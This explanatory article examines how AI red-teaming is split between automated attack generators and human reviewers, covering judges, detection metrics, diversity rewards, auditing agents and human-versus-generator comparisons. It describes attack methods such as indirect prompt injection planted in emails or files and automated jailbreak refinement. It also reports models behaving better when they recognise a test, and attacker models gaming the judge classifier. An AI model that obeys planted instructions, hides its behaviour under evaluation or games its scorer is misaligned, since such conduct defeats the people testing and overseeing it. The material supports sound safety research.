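# Dividing AI red-teaming between automated attack generators and people without weakening human judgment

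## What red-teaming involves and how detection is measured

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking or probing an AI system to find harmful or unwanted behaviour before the public or somebody hostile does. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the idea back to the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, who from the thirteenth century argued against candidates for sainthood. The name "red-teaming" comes from the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security.

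The term "red-teaming" is still used loosely. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six published exercises and surveyed the research literature, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for success.

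### One failure, from search to repair

In an invented example, an online shop runs a chat assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about its products. A customer asks whether a wooden toy is safe for a two-year-old. The assistant replies that the toy has passed a laboratory's choking test and gives a certificate number, but no such certificate exists. Nobody at the shop knows the assistant does this, and a red team has two weeks to find the assistant's faults.

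The team begins by choosing what to test. If its instructions list rude replies, leaked addresses and unauthorised discounts, the certificate may never come up. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. To measure the effect of wording, they took five real sets of instructions, reworded each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave them all to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that defined harm were associated with fewer successes. The wording people choose therefore affects the results even when software writes every attack.

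During the attack itself, a human red-teamer might pose as an anxious grandparent, press for proof, and change approach when the assistant hedges. An automated attack generator, usually another language model, can write thousands of such questions and often revises them based on the replies. Some systems also automate the set-up. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one from the vendor Dreadnode, in which an operator states the goal in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the attack programs.

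To run an attack, testers send it to the target model, the system under test, and keep a record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording intermediate steps, such as calls to outside tools. In the case of the toy, a log showing that the assistant never opened the shop's certificate database would be better evidence that it made up its answer than the reply alone.

An automated judge (a classifier or a language model) often makes the first decision about which replies are failures. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats attacker, judge and target as the three basic components of automated red-teaming. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge classifies as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that 66 of the 76 red-teaming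 papers they reviewed report this rate.

Suppose the judge flags 300 replies. Triage means deciding which of them people should review, and in what order. For example, 250 may be near-copies of one claim, and replies about car seats should be reviewed before replies about tea towels. Adjudication means deciding whether a flagged reply is a real failure, and how serious it is. This can be slow, because someone has to look up the certificate and perhaps call the laboratory. Wan and colleagues noticed while labelling responses themselves that an annotator who cannot check a claim about an unfamiliar country may accept a fabrication as plausible. A made-up certificate number with the right number of digits can lead to the same mistake. Once a failure has been confirmed in adjudication and recorded, it is called a finding.

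Repair might mean restricting the assistant to certificates in the shop's own database. Retesting repeats the old attacks and should add new ones, because the repaired assistant may stop inventing certificate numbers but still invent test results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises turning each discovered attack into a regression test, a check that every new version must pass before release. Outsiders see little of this last stage, and Gillespie and colleagues remark that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams identify have been fixed.

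### Two early experiments

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers to red-team an AI assistant manually. The workers held open-ended conversations with the assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from some 50 people, and a few workers padded their output by repeatedly reusing one template.

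The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement was weak. Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers also labelled each attack from a list of 20 topics, and they often chose "Other" because the list didn't cover all the harms people were finding.

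A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The model generated half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored the answers for offensiveness, flagging 18,444 (3.7%). Perez and colleagues wrote that a classifier that raises many false alarms should only be used to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check, and that one that overlooks whole kinds of failure is worse. They offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

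Most published red-teaming work is now automated. Of the 228 exercises and methods in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 are automated and 38 are manual. The review covers only public reports, so the ratio probably reflects what researchers publish more than how companies divide their red-teaming time.

### Why teams automate, and what they may lose

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, list the usual reasons for automating before criticising them: it saves time and money, it scales, and it spares people from disturbing material. In the two experiments of 2022, the automated method generated half a million questions, while people produced fewer than 39,000 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers' pay alone came to at least $60,000, and that the total, including engineering and computing,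 was at least ten times that. An automated exercise would also incur much of that total.

In *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who review or generate harmful content for a living, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22, including seven red-teamers. The paper reports intrusive thoughts, poorer sleep, constant wariness and "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. Doing the job better could make some red-teamers feel worse about what they had made the model produce.

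Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, explain why producing such material may affect people differently from only reviewing it. A moderator reviews other people's material, whereas a red-teamer has to play the abuser or the extremist and help to make it. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not help much. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, which they cite, people showed bodily signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew to be unreal. These are comparisons with other kinds of work and experiments, but Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured the effects on red-teamers directly. Twenty people from South Korean regional universities, whose graduates face a stigma, spent 45 minutes provoking chatbots into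 repeating the stereotype about them. Distress and negative mood rose steeply, and the participants' regard for their own group fell. Individual self-esteem and positive mood did not change. Many felt a stronger sense of agency afterwards, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. The study had no comparison group, and the second survey came straight after the task, so it does not show how long the distress lasts.

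Other red-teaming work seems to cause people little distress. Fifteen of the reviewers at Anthropic answered surveys about their mood, and "upset" averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. An imaginary toy certificate doesn't distress anyone either, so the shop's reasons for automating would be volume and cost. Where the material is vile, an attack generator takes over the role-play, which may be the worst part. One red-teamer in the *AURA* interviews found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts and to be able to think "I didn't come up with this". But somebody still has to read the flagged replies, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation may make these people less visible and draw support away from them.

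Zhang and colleagues argue in their 2025 article that relying too much on automation can erode red-teamers' agency and their ability to oversee the process. Their evidence comes from content moderation, where automated filters can wrongly flag so many posts that moderators are distracted from the harmful ones. They had no measurements of red-teamers' skill before or after automation.

The human judgment that might be at risk in red-teaming consists of three abilities: noticing something unexpected, deciding whether it matters, and knowing when the test itself is wrong. A reviewer shows the first when they are checking the shop's assistant for rudeness and stop at a polite reply because the certificate number looks odd. Deciding whether something matters means being able to explain why an invented safety test for a toddler's toy is more serious than an invented design award for a tea towel.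 Knowing when the test is wrong might mean realising that forty certificates marked as fake are genuine, and that the judge has been checking them against last year's database. Reviewing a queue of flagged outputs gives people plenty of practice at deciding whether something matters, but probably much less at the other two.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A person or program that sorts outputs into failures and non-failures can make two kinds of correct judgment and two kinds of error. Flagging the fake certificate is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a genuine certificate is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

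A member of Wan and colleagues' team read 1,040 model responses to attacks and labelled 48 as harmful. The team then ran automated judges over the same responses. The counts for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, are as follows.

| | Failure, by the human label | Harmless, by the human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 hits | 20 false alarms | 65 |
| **Not flagged** | 3 misses | 972 correct rejections | 975 |
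| **Total** | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The base rate, the share of all examined outputs that are real failures, is 48 in 1,040, or 4.6%. The hit rate is 45 of 48, or 94%, and the false-alarm rate is 20 of 992, or 2%. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, is 45 of 65, or 69%. This judge's attack success rate counts both hits and false alarms, so it is 65 in 1,040, or 6.3%. All these figures depend on the human labels. Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as one explicit reference and not as the truth, which seems right given how weakly the reviewers at Anthropic agreed.

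Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose only one response in a thousand is a real failure, and the classifier's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same (in practice they may shift with the material). Among 100,000 responses, 100 are failures. The classifier catches about 94 of them and raises about 2,014 false alarms. Because failures are rarer, precision drops from 69% to about 4%, and a reviewer finds only about one real failure in every 22 flagged responses.

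It also matters whether a judge is good at telling failures from harmless outputs or just flags readily. One of the judges in the same comparison scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as failures gave an attack success rate of 4.6%. Counting only 5s gave 1.3%, or about 14 responses, so at least 34 of the 48 labelled failures were missed. The scores were the same in both counts, and only the threshold for flagging changed. Perez and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, in which a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

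Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar engineering and psychology in the 1950s, gives each quantity its own number. Write *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

measures the ability to tell failures from harmless outputs, and

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

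measures reluctance to flag. Two other classifiers from the comparison show why one number will not do. The HarmBench classifier had 21 misses and 6 false alarms, and OpenAI's Moderation tool had 35 and 45. Their reluctance is almost the same, with *c* at about 1.2 for both, against 0.3 for Llama Guard 3. Their ability is far apart: *d′* is about 2.7 for HarmBench and 1.1 for Moderation, against 3.6 for Llama Guard 3.

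People's performance splits in the same way. If a reviewer's hit rate falls from 90% in the morning to 60% by late afternoon, the reviewer may have become worse at spotting failures, or may now want stronger evidence before flagging anything. The hit rate alone isn't enough to tell which. If false alarms have also fallen, the reviewer has at least become more reluctant to flag. If false alarms have held steady or risen, the reviewer has become worse at distinguishing failures from acceptable outputs.

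## How automated attack generators search, and what they are not told to look for

An automated attack generator works in a loop. Somebody gives it a goal, such as getting a shop's AI assistant to insult a customer. The generator writes an attack, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply. Then either the generator uses the score to revise the attack, or a training program uses it to adjust the generator itself. The loop can run for thousands of rounds before a person reads any of the replies.

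A general form of the objective is

*R* = *S* + *λN*

where *R* is the reward for one attack. *S* is the judge's score for the reply, from 0 for harmless to 1 for a clear failure. *N* measures how unlike the earlier attacks the new one is, and *λ* sets how much that counts. To calculate *N*, software usually turns each attack into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the most similar earlier attack and subtracts that similarity from 1, so an exact repeat has an *N* of 0.

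Suppose the generator already has one attack that reliably gets an insult out of the shop's assistant. Repeating it gives *S* = 1 and *N* = 0. An innocent question about delivery times, which the generator has never tried, gives *S* = 0 and *N* = 0.8. A new line of attack that partly works gives *S* = 0.7 and *N* = 0.8. If *λ* is 0, the repeat scores highest. If *λ* is 0.5, the new attack scores highest with 1.1, against 1 for the repeat and 0.4 for the delivery question. If *λ* is 2, the delivery question scores 1.6, more than the repeat, even though it gets no insult. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that real generators often repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work.

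### Why generators repeat themselves

A generator rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for varying its methods. If one approach works 62% of the time and the alternatives work 52% of the time, it earns the most by using the first approach every time, even though the alternatives would also expose many failures.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this process in an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each goal the attacker wrote 16 attacks, and a classifier marked each one as a success or a failure. The training program then compared every attack with the average for its group:

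advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The program then makes the successful wording more likely and the failed wording less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. Early in training, only 39% of the groups produced a signal, so the attacker learned first from the goals that were already easiest to reach.

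Tava ran the training three times, for 24 updates each. By the end, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on 58% to 85% of the test goals, up from 4% or less. The spread of its attacks, measured by the distance between embeddings, had fallen by 37% to 39%. One family of strategies grew from 14% of successful attacks to 63%. In two of the runs the spread rose before it fell, so a team that checked only the early updates would have missed the decline.

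The target was also being trained during these runs, and it might have caused the narrowing by learning to block one type of attack after another. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by freezing the target in one run, and the attacks narrowed sooner. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the frozen target kept 50% of its original spread, compared with 89% for the attacker facing a changing target. After 24 updates, both kept a little over half. By then, more than four in five attacks in the run with the changing target began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the rest 52%, which are the figures in the example above. Tava attributes the narrowing to the success-only reward. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but each condition ran only once and none of them changed the reward.

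### Refinement, trained attackers and archives

Iterative refinement needs no training. A language model writes an attack, receives the reply and its score, and tries again. A well-known version, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), optimises one attack for one goal, so any variety has to come from the list of goals. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) points out that people have to write that list, so their work grows in proportion to the number of attacks they want.

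Other developers train the attacker and put variety into the reward. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They first had a language model turn thousands of attacks by human red-teamers into specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal, with this reward:

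*R* = *R*<sub>success</sub> × *R*<sub>example</sub> × *R*<sub>style</sub> × *R*<sub>length</sub>

*R*<sub>success</sub> is the judge's score. *R*<sub>example</sub> applies to the first attempt and rewards similarity to a sample attack for that goal. Because the samples vary, this keeps the attacks different from one another. *R*<sub>style</sub> applies to later attempts and rewards differences from the earlier ones. *R*<sub>length</sub> penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text.

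Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from scoring well when one of them is near zero. In the shop example, the repeated insult now scores 1 × 0 = 0, the delivery question scores 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the new attack that partly works scores 0.56.

Two attacks that use the same trick can have embeddings that are far apart because their subjects differ. For the style term, Beutel and colleagues therefore subtract the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compare what is left. The remainder is *φ*<sub>style</sub> = *φ* − *φP*, where *φ* is the embedding and *P* projects it onto the directions that the goals occupy.

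Their test on unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo shows what each kind of reward bought. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| How the attacker worked | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with an earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained on specific goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
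| The same, plus a reward for overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus a reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training on success alone removed nearly all the variety in the attacks. Adding the style reward restored much of it but lowered success by 17 points. However, results varied a lot between training runs, and the measure of variety is doubtful. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the earlier novelty method looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their variety score.

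The attackers also mostly learned to trigger OpenAI's general moderation classifier, which supplied part of the success score, instead of achieving their specific goals. Measured against those goals, the attacker trained on goals and examples succeeded 15% of the time, and the two with an added reward for difference succeeded 3%. A team that saw only the 86% success score would think the attacker had achieved most of the 654 goals in the test.

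Later work has improved the diversity reward without making it dependable. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but weaken as training continues. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but with some settings it made training collapse for reasons the researchers could not explain. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards the attacker for covering more strategies, and found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best earlier method. However, its list of strategies is fixed, so it cannot add new ones that emerge during training.

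An archive of attacks sorted by type builds variety into the search. Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of attack, with one attack stored in each of the 100 cells. In each round, the software picks a stored attack and a different cell, favouring cells whose attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to suit that cell. The target replies, and a judge compares the reply with the one that the cell's current attack produced. The software keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful reply. A good attack in one cell can become the starting point for an attack in another.

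After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against two of Meta's Llama models. In a test on 100 specified harms, the archive method got harmful replies for 41, and PAIR, using the same language model, got them for 11, according to one safety classifier. With a stricter classifier, the figures were 7 and 1.

A full grid can still contain a hundred versions of much the same attack, so the software discards rewrites that are too close to the original. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched this filter off, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording across the grid also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several attacks in each cell. People choose the rows and columns in advance, which Samvelyan and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

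### Auditing agents

An auditing agent builds a situation around the target. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short description of a situation to test, called a "seed". An auditor model uses the seed to invent a user, write the target's background instructions, simulate any tools and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists 38 built-in scoring dimensions.

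Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) brought the number of seeds to 181 and tried to make the situations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A classifier now checks the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Together, the classifier and rewritten seeds produced a median 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But they also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so inconspicuous that the target models missed them.

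Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic passed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, and a companion tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in depth. The latest release that Meridian Labs lists is 3.0.9.

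In Petri's standard set-up, the judge scores a conversation only after it ends, so the score doesn't steer the auditor. The auditor responds to the target's replies, and people read transcripts and revise the seeds between runs. One of the judge's dimensions covers anything "concretely concerning or dangerous", so Petri has a better chance of recording an unexpected failure than a generator tuned to a single score. But somebody still has to think of a situation where the failure would occur. Anthropic's developers say most of their work on seeds is brainstorming possible behaviours and situations. They also warn that a model's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke each behaviour, a number they call "largely arbitrary".

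### How instructions set the limits of the search

Each of these systems starts from instructions that a person wrote. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, how narrowly they specified the risk, and whether they had examples or a definition of harm. Some were a single sentence and others ran to more than 500 words. Instructions for models usually began by assigning a role, while those for people usually began with the purpose of the exercise and often included rules about what not to do.

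For their experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five texts written for people and reworded each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions, or frames. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each frame and used PAIR to refine them against five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and a single model judged them all.

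| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in between / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of attacks implies, because the examples and definitions came with only five original texts, and some other difference between those texts could explain the results.

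The researchers did control how precisely the instructions named the harm, and the effect depended on the type of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, fewer attacks succeeded with each increase in precision. Psychological harm was the only type for which successes rose again at the most precise level. The main patterns reappeared when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but the four features in the table together explain only about 6% of the variation in the statistical model.

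The choice of harm mattered more, affecting the results almost as much as the choice of target model. Switching between kinds of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching between target models. This is one reason Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". If an exercise turns up few psychological harms, the model may be safe in that respect, or the instructions may have been poor at eliciting them.

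Their other reason is that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover, such as the shop's invented certificate. This reason doesn't depend on the experiment, which counted successful attacks and not the kinds of failure they exposed.

### Failures that earn no reward

In the formula at the start of this section, the target's reply affects the score only through *S*. If the judge scores rudeness, a polite reply with an invented certificate number gets 0, just as a truthful one does. The novelty term *N* doesn't help find the invented number, because it compares attacks only with other attacks. A generator could find a hundred different ways to provoke the same insult and get a high novelty score each time. Samvelyan and colleagues call the search for varied responses "a separate problem" from their own search for varied prompts.

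Training can even push the generator away from an unexpected failure. Suppose one of 16 attacks draws out the fake certificate and four others draw out insults. In Tava's method, the certificate attack gets a negative advantage, so the generator becomes less likely to write similar attacks. In an archive, an attack that draws out an insult would probably replace the certificate attack in its cell.

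A scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may succeed by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. If the shop added certificates to its list and the judge flagged every certificate number without checking it, the generator could get the highest score by asking about toys whose certificates are genuine.

The interface also limits which faults a generator can find. Tava's attackers sent single messages, so they could not find a fault that appears only after a long conversation. A generator that can send only text will miss a fault that depends on an uploaded photograph. If the judge receives only the assistant's words, it cannot detect that the assistant has promised a refund and entered the wrong amount in the shop's accounts.

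A novel failure is a type of failure that nobody set up the generator or the judge to look for. A generator may still produce one by accident, and the log will record it. But if the judge gives a fake certificate a score of 0, for example, it will sit in the log among thousands of harmless replies, and the team will see it only if they also read replies that the judge did not flag.

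## What people and automated generators each find

The vendor Dreadnode runs a free website called Crucible, where users practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, the user has to get the model to reveal a secret string of characters. Users can type into a chat window or connect a program, for which the site supplies sample code. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

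The main measure was the share of attempted challenges that users eventually solved. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they worked on by hand and 69.5% of those where they used any automation. They solved 76.9% when they used only automation and 63.1% when they combined it with manual work. Few users automated, and only 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved any automation.

When manual work succeeded, it was often quicker than automation, with a median time to a solution of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. Mulla and colleagues report that manual work was typically 5.2 times faster, although those two medians differ by a factor of nearly eight.

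### What the Crucible figures compare

Users chose their own methods, and those who could program an attack may also have been more skilled or more determined. Any difference in which challenges the two groups tried doesn't explain the gap. The paper's figures for each challenge imply that manual users would still have solved only about 48% if they had tried the same mix of challenges as the automated users.

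Persistence could explain more of it, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged 8. But the researchers had not asked users whether they automated their attacks, so they inferred it from the logs. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier relied most heavily on the number of requests, so someone who typed three messages and lost interest counts as a manual failure.

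Persistence is an advantage of automation. One automated session reached a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, and most people would have given up long before that. The study therefore compares amounts of effort as well as methods. It also compares people using programs with people working without them, since somebody had to write or adapt each program and point it at the target.

Mulla and colleagues attribute the speed of successful manual work to intuition and creative leaps. They didn't measure creativity, and they warn that people have no reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes. Their results by type of challenge also don't fit the explanation well. Manual work was faster on challenges they class as systematic exploration, where a program should do best, and automation was faster on those involving outside systems.

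Dreadnode has a commercial interest in automation, so an independent replication would be useful. More fundamentally, every challenge had a known goal and software that confirmed when a user had reached it, so the results don't cover the discovery of other faults.

### People against generators on set goals

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes a competition in which more than 500 participants between them succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of earlier attacks succeeded in none. The fixed attacks could not adapt to the target's responses, so the result is better evidence for adapting an attack than for having a person do it.

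A later comparison used a generator that could adapt. It took its scenarios from a competition in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will obey them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in line with attempts until the end, so the participants had apparently not run out of working attacks. The organisers had told them exactly which harmful action to cause.

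*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack generator that OpenAI trained with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. They ran it on the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement (*GPT‑Red*, 2026), the generator succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%.

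The 13% is hard to interpret because the announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while the paper discusses the comparison in terms of average attack success rates. If 100 people attack one scenario and 13 succeed, the average success rate is 13%, even though people have broken the scenario. The competition was also open to anyone, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average participant's performance is a poor guide to how a professional red team would do.

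Even so, the generator's lead is large, and the paper gives some idea why. GPT-5.5, a model without the special training, roughly matched the human average when it wrote one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. The human participants could also see the target's replies before they submitted an attack, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference.

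OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the competition against the new model, none worked. New attacks by GPT-Red worked less than 4% of the time. The replay doesn't show that people would fail against GPT-5.6, because the human attacks dated from 2025 and nobody had a chance to adapt them.

GPT-Red also weakens the claim that generators only recombine what people have taught them. An early version produced a type of attack that OpenAI considered new, and that worked up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1. Another research group independently discovered the same type at about the same time. The method was new, but the training rewarded the result, which was an agent obeying instructions planted by an outsider. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red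 misses.

### How little testing methods overlap

A success rate doesn't show whether two methods find the same failures. Software security has older evidence on this question. In 2011, Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams compared four ways of finding security flaws in two open-source medical records systems. The two manual methods were exploratory testing, in which people follow their instincts and experience, and systematic testing, in which they work through a written plan. The two automated methods were a program that attacks the running system and static analysis, which scans the source code for suspicious patterns. Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011) gives the detailed counts.

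Static analysis found 1,371 real flaws. Of these, exploratory testers also found 5, systematic testers 6 and the attack program 5. But the attack program found 732 flaws in total, and the systematic testers found 100. Two-thirds of the flaws the systematic testers found were gaps in the systems' audit records, which don't show up as a suspicious line of code.

These counts exaggerate the differences. In one of the systems, 984 of the flaws that static analysis found were calls to the same badly protected database function, which a tester could report as a single flaw. Still, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, a 2013 extension of the work, added a third system and again found that the flaws one tool identified were "largely orthogonal" to those others identified.

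In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), Elder, Zahan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger medical records system and used stricter counting rules.

| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by people | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Systematic testing by people | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated attacks on the running system | 23 | 17 | 13 |
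| Static analysis of the code | 823 | 142 | 822 |

Of the 1,033 distinct flaws, 1,003 turned up through only one method. Static analysis has no close counterpart in red-teaming a language model, because the model's faults aren't in readable lines of code. But even leaving out the flaws that only static analysis found, 181 of the other 211 turned up through only one method.

Exploratory testers found the largest number of severe flaws, which is probably the most favourable figure in this literature for human-led testing. However, this took 62 students, and 100 of the severe flaws belonged to one very common type. Finding many serious examples of a familiar fault is valuable, but it differs from discovering an unfamiliar one. Exploratory testing had done much worse in Austin's study, finding 12 flaws in one system and none in the other. The systematic testers also found all 12.

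Two automated methods can differ just as much. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) ran two test programs on the same two data-analysis agents. Together, the programs found 24 failures that were new to the testers, with no overlap. One program asked ordinary analytical questions and exposed faulty database queries and an agent that invented parts of a database's structure. The other sent hostile prompts and exposed leaks of storage locations and hidden instructions. The programs were designed to send different kinds of input, which explains some of the difference.

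The invented database structure resembles the online shop's invented safety certificate in that an ordinary question is enough to bring out either. A generator instructed to attack may never ask such a question. A second program with a different purpose could therefore provide some of the variety that a team hopes to get from people. When different methods find few of the same flaws, many others may remain unfound, and statistical methods can estimate how many.

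### People and AI agents on the same system

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents search a university network of about 8,000 machines for security flaws. This was conventional security testing rather than red-teaming of an AI model, but it is useful here because nobody gave either side a list of flaws to find.

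The professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them, from 3 to 13 each. Most of them found the same two flaws, but typically only one or two people found each of the others. Even among people, findings overlap little, so a comparison with human testers depends heavily on how many testers there are.

One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 reports, nine of them valid, and cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and only 55% of its reports were valid.

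Each side found something that the other missed. Eight of the ten people found they could take control of Windows machines through a browser-based remote console. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical interfaces, reported some minor faults in the same console and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that modern browsers could not load. The people gave up on that server when their browsers failed, although six of them had found the same flaw in a newer one. These differences come more from each side's tools than from any difference in imagination, and better computer-using agents may already have eliminated the first.

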